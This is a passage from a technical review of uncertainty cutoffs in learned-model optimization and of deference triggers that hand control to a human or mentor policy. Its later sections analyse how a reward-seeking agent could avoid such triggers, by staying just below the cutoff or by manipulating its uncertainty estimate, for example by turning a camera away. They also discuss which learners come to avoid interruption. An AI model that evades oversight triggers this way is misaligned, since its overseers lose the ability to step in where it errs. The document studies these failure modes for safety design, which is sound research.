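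Without a comparison group, errors that were already in a model can be mistaken for effects of the optimizer. An earlier study of drug design optimized molecules against one model's score, found that similar models scored the results much lower, and concluded that the optimizer was exploiting quirks of the first model. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) found the same disagreement on ordinary molecules. In one dataset, the molecules that a model trained on half the data rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 on a model trained on the other half.

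When Langevin and colleagues used models that agreed on ordinary molecules, the gap largely disappeared during optimization too. Their test measures agreement between models, so it can't detect mistakes that all the models share. Some of the optimized molecules were still chemically implausible.

### Calibrating on returned designs

Thind and colleagues' remedy, selected-risk calibration, sets the margin using the designs that the optimizer returns. The margin can vary with the model's estimated error σ̂(x):

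m(x) = η · ((1 − θ) + θ · σ̂(x)/σ̄),

where σ̄ is the median estimated error, η sets the overall size and θ sets the shape. At θ = 0 the margin is constant, and at θ = 1 it is proportional to the estimated error. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each of five values of θ, adjust η until the returned designs sacrifice a chosen amount of objective value on average.
2. Solve 300 new problems with each shape, check the designs in the simulator, and keep the shape with the fewest failures.
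3. Fix that margin and solve another 300 problems.
4. Certify the margin if at most 19 of these 300 designs fail.

The target was a failure probability of at most 12 percent. The threshold of 19 failures in 300, or 6.3 percent, is stricter because with 40 margins in the study, some could pass by luck. The probability that every certified margin meets the target is at least 95 percent.

The procedure certified 28 of the 40 margins. Thind and colleagues tested 22 of these on 200 new problems each, and the highest failure rate was 5 percent. Eight rejected margins had failure rates of 13 to 20 percent in the same test.

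They also tried a more flexible correction, fitted partly to the errors at returned designs, but without the certification step. The last two rows of the table compare it with a larger constant margin at about the same cost in objective value:

| Share of returned designs that failed | Methane reactor | Chemical plant | Water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 48.8% | 36.6% | 50.7% |
| Conformal margin for 90% of random designs | 48.5% | 35.2% | 48.5% |
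| Larger constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Correction fitted to returned designs | 7% | 8% | 10% |

The correction did better because it tightened the limit mainly where the optimizer had found errors. Its advantage was smaller where the model was already accurate. On the water network, a method that combines five models had a failure rate of 7 percent at the same cost.

A constant margin can also work if it is large enough. On the reactor, raising the target coverage from 90 to 99 percent protected every returned design for one type of model, but made the objective 20 to 26 percent worse. For a neural network, the stricter margin still covered only 76 to 96 percent of returned designs.

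Selecting and certifying one margin takes 1,800 simulator runs, which could instead have provided data for a better model. The certificate also applies only to problems like the ones sampled, solved with the same optimizer.

### Keeping designs near the data

A limit on distance from the training data is closer to an uncertainty cutoff. Engineers call the region it allows a validity domain. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) lists hard boundaries around the data and a soft penalty on distance from it. A common hard boundary is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every design in the data.

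Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, give a small example. The true cost of a design x is (x − 1.75)², and the data are at 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. A straight line fitted to these points slopes upwards, so its minimum over the hull of the data is at the edge, x = 1. The line predicts a cost of 0.09 there, but the true cost is 0.56.

Their alternative also restricts the predicted cost by requiring each pair of design and predicted cost to lie in the convex hull of the recorded pairs of designs and costs. The optimizer then stops at x = 1.375, where the predicted cost is 0.28 and the true cost is 0.14. This solution is still at the edge of what the rule permits, but the prediction error has fallen from 0.47 to 0.14.

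Zhu and Burer ran 37,800 experiments on seven test functions. With evenly spread data, the median error at the returned design was 61 to 100 percent as large with the ordinary hull as with simple minimum and maximum limits on each variable, and 9 to 102 percent as large with the extended hull. Enlarging the extended hull almost always increased the error. But designs with more accurate predictions weren't consistently closer to the true best design.

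The shape of the boundary can greatly affect the result. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber et al., 2020) compared the convex hull with a one-class classifier, which learns the outline of the data from the recorded points alone. In one test, the data formed a banana shape and lower values were better. The hull included the hollow of the banana, where there were no data. The optimizer chose a design at the hull's edge, where the model predicted −5.2 but the true value was about 3.3. With the classifier, it chose a design close to the true best one in the permitted area, and the error was 0.11.

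Across eight datasets, the error exceeded 1.6 four times with the hull but never exceeded 0.70 with the classifier. The hull also did badly on one dataset without a hollow or a hole, because a few stray points had stretched it into areas with little data. An uncertainty cutoff set at the highest recorded disagreement could also be sensitive to a few stray points. Schweidtmann and colleagues also optimized the air flow in a sulfur recovery plant, but had no physical model to check the result against.

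Staying near the data doesn't ensure that a design meets its requirement. When Thind and colleagues confined designs to a convex hull, 7.5 to 31.5 percent still failed, depending on the run, at the setting that sacrificed the least objective value. Even that setting sacrificed more than the corrections in the table.

### Similarity cutoffs for new molecules

Chemists call the region where they trust a model its applicability domain. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, used such domains in a search for cancer drugs. Three models predicted a molecule's activity against a cancer-related protein, its stability in the body and its ability to cross membranes. A molecule received its predicted reward if it was similar enough to at least one molecule in each model's training data, and zero otherwise.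 As in MOReL, there was no penalty for uncertainty inside the cutoff.

An outer search set the similarity cutoffs by rewarding both strictness and good predictions. It chose 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for membrane crossing, where 1 means two molecules have the same recorded structural features. Average similarity stayed above all three cutoffs during the design run, but an average can't show whether individual molecules clustered just above them. A design run without cutoffs found molecules with good predictions that looked very different from known drugs.

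Yoshizawa and colleagues tested the search by removing known drugs from the training data, and it rediscovered one of them, gefitinib. In another test, it rediscovered molecules that laboratory measurements had already shown to be active. These results show that the cutoffs left room for good designs. But the team didn't synthesize the new molecules, so the results don't show how many of those would fail.

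Similar molecules sometimes have very different activity, which chemists call an activity cliff. A similarity cutoff can therefore admit a badly wrong prediction even for a molecule well inside the domain.

A hard cutoff can also be difficult for an optimizer to learn. *Integrating Pharmacokinetics and Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Approaches in Generative Drug Design* made membership of the domain a yes-or-no objective. More than 40 percent of generated molecules were inside the domain, but training didn't raise that share in every scenario. The paper suggests using a continuous distance instead, because it would give the optimizer better feedback.

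### Reweighting the data for designed proteins

Conformal prediction can sometimes account for the optimizer's choices. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, studied protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins determines which new ones to propose. Their method gives each measured protein x a weight of

probability of x under the design procedure / probability of x in the training data.

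If the design procedure picks a protein ten times as often as the training process did, the prediction error for that protein counts ten times as much. The method also accounts for how different training data would have produced a different model, and therefore different designs.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested this on 8,192 variants of fluorescent proteins whose brightness was already known. The design procedure chose proteins at random, with a setting called λ controlling how strongly it favored those with high predicted brightness. For blue fluorescence, the intervals contained the true brightness about 90 percent of the time, as intended, and never more than 92.4 percent. But they widened as λ increased, and with little training data and a high λ, many covered the whole range of possible values.

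Coverage again stayed near 90 percent in a second experiment, on proteins that form the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. At the highest λ, more than 17 percent of designs received an infinitely wide interval. The guarantee still held, but those intervals were no use for judging the designs.

These experiments had no cutoff, and the method can fail with one. It requires that any set of designs with zero probability under the training process also have zero probability under the design procedure. Thind and colleagues prove that an optimizer that returns designs exactly on a learned limit usually breaks this condition. Random training points almost never fall exactly on that limit, so the weights the method needs don't exist.

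### From one design to many steps

In design problems, optimizing against an imperfect learned limit is enough to cause failure. These problems have no later rewards to estimate, so the inflated values that short rollouts can produce don't explain the failures. The same problem should affect a policy whose predicted reward keeps rising up to its cutoff.

But a policy that acts at random doesn't stop exactly on a line, so the weights for reweighting may exist. However, an episode's weight is the product of one ratio per step. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the recorded one to take each action in a 100-step episode, that episode's weight is about 14,000. A handful of recorded episodes could then determine the whole estimate.

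A policy also has many more chances to fail than a single design. A 5 percent failure rate may be acceptable for one design, but if a policy had the same chance of failing at every step, independently, 64 percent of 20-step episodes would include a failure. The model's errors can also compound over a rollout. Testing the finished policy on fresh episodes, as some methods for chance constraints do, would account for both problems, but an offline learner can't run that test in the real environment.

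## When crossing the cutoff hands control to a mentor

A designer can also keep an uncertainty cutoff in place while an agent acts in the real environment. When estimated uncertainty passes the cutoff, a mentor takes over, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. This rule is a deference trigger, and it helps only if it fires where the agent is wrong. An agent that loses reward by deferring has an incentive to act where the trigger doesn't fire. The main experiments on asking for help don't test that incentive directly, because their agents don't train for reward while an uncertainty trigger is active.

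### What a silent trigger is worth

Suppose an agent predicts a return of 10 from its own plan and expects the mentor to earn 7. It then expects to gain 3 by staying below the cutoff and keeping control. If the plan's true return is 4, the agent ends up with 3 less than the mentor would have earned.

The apparent gain from not asking for help is the agent's predicted return minus the mentor's, plus any penalty for asking. The real gain depends on the true return, so the incentive not to ask is harmful when the agent expects to do better than the mentor but would actually do worse. Model exploitation makes this more likely.

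The incentive can lead the agent to choose a plan just below the cutoff. Suppose the agent's preferred plan has a predicted return of 12 but an uncertainty slightly above the cutoff. The mentor would take over, so the plan is worth only 7 to the agent. If a small change brings the uncertainty just below the cutoff and lowers the predicted return to 10, the agent gains 3 by making it. Entering MOReL's HALT state reduces the return far more than handing over to a competent mentor does, so an agent has less reason to stay well below a cutoff that hands control to a mentor.

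If the mentor does better than the agent expects to do alone, the agent has a reason to seek out uncertainty instead of avoiding it. For example, an agent that expects to earn 10 alone seems to gain 2 by deferring to a mentor who earns 12. A penalty for getting help can offset this.

If the agent loses no reward by deferring, it has no incentive to stay below the cutoff. A designer could give the agent a reward of 3 whenever the mentor takes over, which makes the two options equal. But this reward has to match the agent's prediction, so an agent that overestimates its plan by more needs a larger one.

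An agent trained only to imitate the mentor's actions also has no incentive to stay below the cutoff, because it doesn't compare returns.

An agent can avoid setting off the trigger by choosing which states it visits or by influencing the uncertainty estimate. Choosing states requires no knowledge of the trigger, because ordinary training reinforces whatever earns more reward. The agent can influence the estimate if it controls the data or sensors behind it. For example, a robot could turn its camera away from an unfamiliar object, which might lower the estimated uncertainty without making its predictions more accurate. A margin offers some protection against an agent that chooses states, but little against one that can lower the estimate as far as it needs.

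### Deferring on worst-case value

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that has no fixed uncertainty level for deferring. It considers many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. At each step, it does the following:

1. Take the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds β, a pessimism setting such as 0.95.
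2. Find the plan with the highest worst-case value among these models, and call that value Y.
3. Draw a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculate the value X of letting the mentor act.
4. Draw a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
5. Defer if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero. Otherwise, follow the plan.

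Values run from 0 to 1. Dividing the returns in the first example by 10 gives the agent's plan a predicted value of 1 and a true value of 0.4, and gives the mentor a value of 0.7. If at least one model from step 1 is right about the plan, the plan's worst-case value is at most 0.4. If no other plan has a better worst case and X is 0.7, the agent defers whenever Z is below 0.3, which has a probability of at least 15 percent at each step. An agent that used its prediction of 1 instead of the worst case would never defer, because X can't exceed 1.

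Each extra model in step 1 can only lower the worst case, so any level of uncertainty can count against a plan. Cohen and Hutter also calculate a plan's value as if the agent would carry it out without ever deferring. A plan therefore gains nothing by making later deferral less likely, and the agent lacks the incentive to avoid triggering it.

Their performance theorem shows that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls towards zero. It assumes that the agent's sets of models include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

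A separate theorem covers events that have never happened, such as an unforeseen catastrophe. One possible model matches the true world until the event and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence from before the event can distinguish this model from the truth. As long as step 1 includes this model, any plan whose next action causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

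If w is that model's initial probability, the probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w. With w = 0.001, setting β to 0.9999 gives a limit of 0.1. Setting it to 0.95 gives a limit of 50, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem requires the event to be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

The proof also limits how much the agent's choice of data can mislead it. Whatever the agent does, the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to a twentieth of its initial value is at most 5 percent.

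An ensemble of a few neural networks has no such guarantee. If the networks share a mistake, even their worst-case estimate can be too optimistic, so the agent may not defer. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is practical only with very simple sets of models. They also give no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

Cohen and Hutter prefer this agent to an imitator because it can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. An agent that can outperform its mentor can lose reward by deferring to it, so the design of the trigger matters.

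### A distance cutoff with a regret bound

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, apply a hard cutoff to distance instead of ensemble disagreement. At every step, their agent observes a situation described by n numbers, then acts or asks the mentor. The payoff, which the agent never observes, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step.

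The algorithm picks a policy from a set of candidates, then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the action that this policy proposes. If the distance to that situation exceeds the cutoff, the agent asks the mentor for help. It also occasionally asks at random, and uses the answers to give more weight to policies that agree with the mentor.

An assumption called local generalization limits the harm a mistake below the cutoff can do. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a situation at distance D from the current one, the probability of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most L·D, where L is a constant. With L = 1 and a cutoff of 0.01, a mistake just below the cutoff adds at most 1 percentage point of risk. But 100 such mistakes could together produce a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, so the proof also has to limit their number.

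Regret here is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Over T steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the cutoff is T^(−2/(2n+1)), the bound on regret is T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of steps with a question is T^(−1/(4n+2)). For a million steps, these formulas give:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Cutoff distance | Regret | Share of steps with a question |
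|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 72% |

Regret and the share of questions both approach zero as T grows, but very slowly when each situation has many dimensions. The result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is learnable in ordinary online problems, where no mistake is catastrophic.

Without that restriction, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and makes the safe action in each one independent of the others, so the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked.

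The regret bound holds despite boundary hugging, as long as its assumptions are met. In one version of the theorem, an adversary may choose each new situation after seeing everything the agent has done. Even if the adversary placed every situation just below the cutoff, the bound would still apply. The theorem requires the mentor's advice to carry over to similar situations but, unlike MOReL's theorem, doesn't require an accurate model.

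However, regret compares the agent with the mentor in the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't count the harm from steering into situations the mentor would have avoided. Plaut and colleagues left open whether a similar guarantee is possible when actions determine later states and some actions can't be undone. An agent that chooses states to avoid setting off a trigger faces that kind of task.

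### Triggers on robots that imitate

Two robot-learning methods from 2021 show how triggers perform when the robot has no incentive to avoid them. In both, the robot learns by imitating a human supervisor.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses separate cutoffs for starting and ending an intervention. The human takes over when a classifier predicts that the robot's action would differ from the human's by more than a set amount. The robot regains control only after the measured difference between their actions falls below a second, lower cutoff. An earlier method, SafeDAgger, uses the classifier's prediction to switch in both directions, so control can pass back and forth repeatedly.

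The separate levels reduced switches of control by 79, 56 and 46 percent on three simulated robots. In a physical fabric smoothing and folding task, LazyDAgger succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with 21 switches, while SafeDAgger succeeded in 2 of 10 with 53 switches. Interventions lasted about 4.1 human actions with LazyDAgger and 1.3 with SafeDAgger. For an agent that loses reward while the human is in control, longer interventions would strengthen the incentive to stay below the trigger.

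Both of LazyDAgger's failures occurred because the robot didn't ask for help even though its action differed greatly from the human's. Nothing in its training rewarded it for avoiding help, so the classifier must have been wrong. In an experiment with a reward-seeking agent, we could blame the incentive only if the agent failed to ask for help more often than this.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, added risk as a second reason for the robot to ask for help. The robot asks if a state is novel, meaning several trained policies disagree about what to do, or risky, meaning a learned estimate of the chance of success is low. A robot may need help in a familiar state because the next movement requires precision, and a trigger based only on uncertainty could miss this.

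In simulation, the robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg:

| Reason for intervening | Successes without help after training | Successes with help |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Human decides when to step in | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

The combination also worked on a surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, succeeding in 12 of 15 trials alone and in all 15 with help. In a study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for the next-best methods, and needed fewer interventions.

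The user chooses how often the robot should ask for help, and the method sets its thresholds from states the robot has already visited. If the user chooses 1 percent, the method sets the novelty threshold at the level that only 1 percent of those states exceed. During training, novelty triggered help on 1.15 percent of steps, and risk triggered it on 0.79 percent.

A reward-seeking robot could avoid crossing even a threshold that moves with its policy, because the threshold depends on old states as well as new ones. Some states always rank in the top 1 percent, but they can all be old ones. Suppose the robot's first 1,000 states have novelties spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the threshold is 0.99. If it then visits only states with novelty below 0.5, and the old scores don't change, the threshold can take 49,000 more steps to fall to 0.5. A threshold based only on recent states would adjust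 faster, but the robot could then raise it by gradually spending more time in novel states.

### Asking for help too late

Trigger failures also occur in agents trained on reward without a mentor. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested such an agent in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the far right during training but appeared in random places during testing. The agent had learned to run right, so during testing it often ran past the coin.

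The researchers gave the agent five triggers, each based on a different measure of its uncertainty about which action to take. They set the thresholds at percentiles of the values seen during training and tested each trigger on 1,000 levels. All five did better than no help, but the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random, at the same overall rate, worked better than all five triggers and about as well as the best method for detecting unusual observations.

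To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules for requesting help, this time on the test levels. The first used the screen image and triggered requests on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The second used only the agent's internal features and triggered requests on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin and 13.4 percent without it, mostly near ledges. The agent's features apparently didn't represent the coin, so a rule based on them couldn't respond to it. Ensemble members that share a network can miss information in the same way.

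The trigger's failure to fire near the coin can't have been a learned way of avoiding the mentor, because asking for help didn't reduce the agent's reward and the agent finished training before it met the mentor. A reward-seeking agent might also avoid the trigger strategically, in addition to failing in this way. Random requests for help would at least be harder to avoid, because the agent couldn't prevent them by choosing which states to visit.

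*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the use of help. For each step that an expert controls, its scoring formula subtracts α times the expert's average reward per step, where α ranges from 0 to 1. If the expert's reward is 10 per episode and α is 0.4, leaving every step to the expert gives a score of 6. A novice that would score 5 alone should therefore hand over every step rather than act alone, but a novice that would score 7 should not.

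A separate coordination policy decides who acts, while the novice's policy stays fixed, so the penalty for asking influences the decision to ask but not the novice's choice of states. The coordination policy can avoid the penalty by leaving the novice in control, without having to bring uncertainty below a threshold.

Danesh and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 2,600 coordination policies from 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policies. Learning when to ask is therefore hard even when the acting policy doesn't adapt to the trigger.

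### Which learners come to avoid interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies whether repeated interruptions teach an agent to avoid them. In its opening example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. The interruptions reduce the average reward for a carrying attempt to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors even though the designer considers carrying more important.

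Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard algorithms that estimate the value of each action from the value of the next one. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state, even if the agent doesn't take it. Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually follows, including one forced by an interruption. If the agent's best next action is worth 10 and the mentor's is worth 7, Q-learning updates the previous action's value towards 10 and Sarsa updates it towards 7 (ignoring discounting and immediate reward). A Sarsa agent therefore learns to avoid the trigger, while a Q-learning agent has no reason to avoid it.

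One of Orseau and Armstrong's examples has two routes. Without interruptions, the better route is worth 2 and the other 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time on the better route, its value falls to 1.75 or less. An agent that includes interruptions in its estimates then takes the worse route forever and never experiences another interruption. A small change to Sarsa prevents this. When an interruption forces an action, the modified version updates its estimate with an action its own policy would have chosen.

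Q-learning's protection requires finitely many states and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. Interruptions must also be random at first and become near-certain only gradually, so that the agent can still explore. A hard trigger that fires every time breaks this condition, because the agent never tries its own actions past the cutoff. Orseau and Armstrong also left it unclear whether all policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can be made safe in this way. PPO, which trained the CoinRun agent, is one of these methods.

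Möhn tested both algorithms on cart-pole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Each time the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right of center, an interruption ended the episode, so even Q-learning stood to lose later reward. Each algorithm also ran without interruptions for comparison, with steps after the first crossing left out:

| Learner | Interruptions | Mean position | Standard deviation | Standard deviations from mean to line |
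|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | No | −0.06 | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| Sarsa | Yes | −0.12 | 0.37 | 3.0 |
| Q-learning | No | −0.07 | 0.49 | 2.2 |
| Q-learning | Yes | −0.16 | 0.39 | 2.9 |

With interruptions, the carts stayed farther from the line on average and varied less in position, the opposite of boundary hugging. But the task gave no incentive to approach the line, since the reward depends on keeping the pole up and not on where the cart is. Möhn found that the work raised more questions than it answered, and was cautious about the results, partly because the position distributions took a long time to settle.

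Direct evidence of boundary hugging below a deference trigger is therefore missing. A modified cart-pole task could provide some. The reward would rise as the cart moved right, and a mentor would take over at the line and return the cart to the center. If the cart settled just left of the line, and did so again after the experimenter moved the line, the agent would be hugging the boundary.

An experimenter would test an uncertainty trigger by basing it on ensemble disagreement instead of the cart's position. They would train agents with and without the trigger, then compare the ensemble's true errors in the states each group visits.
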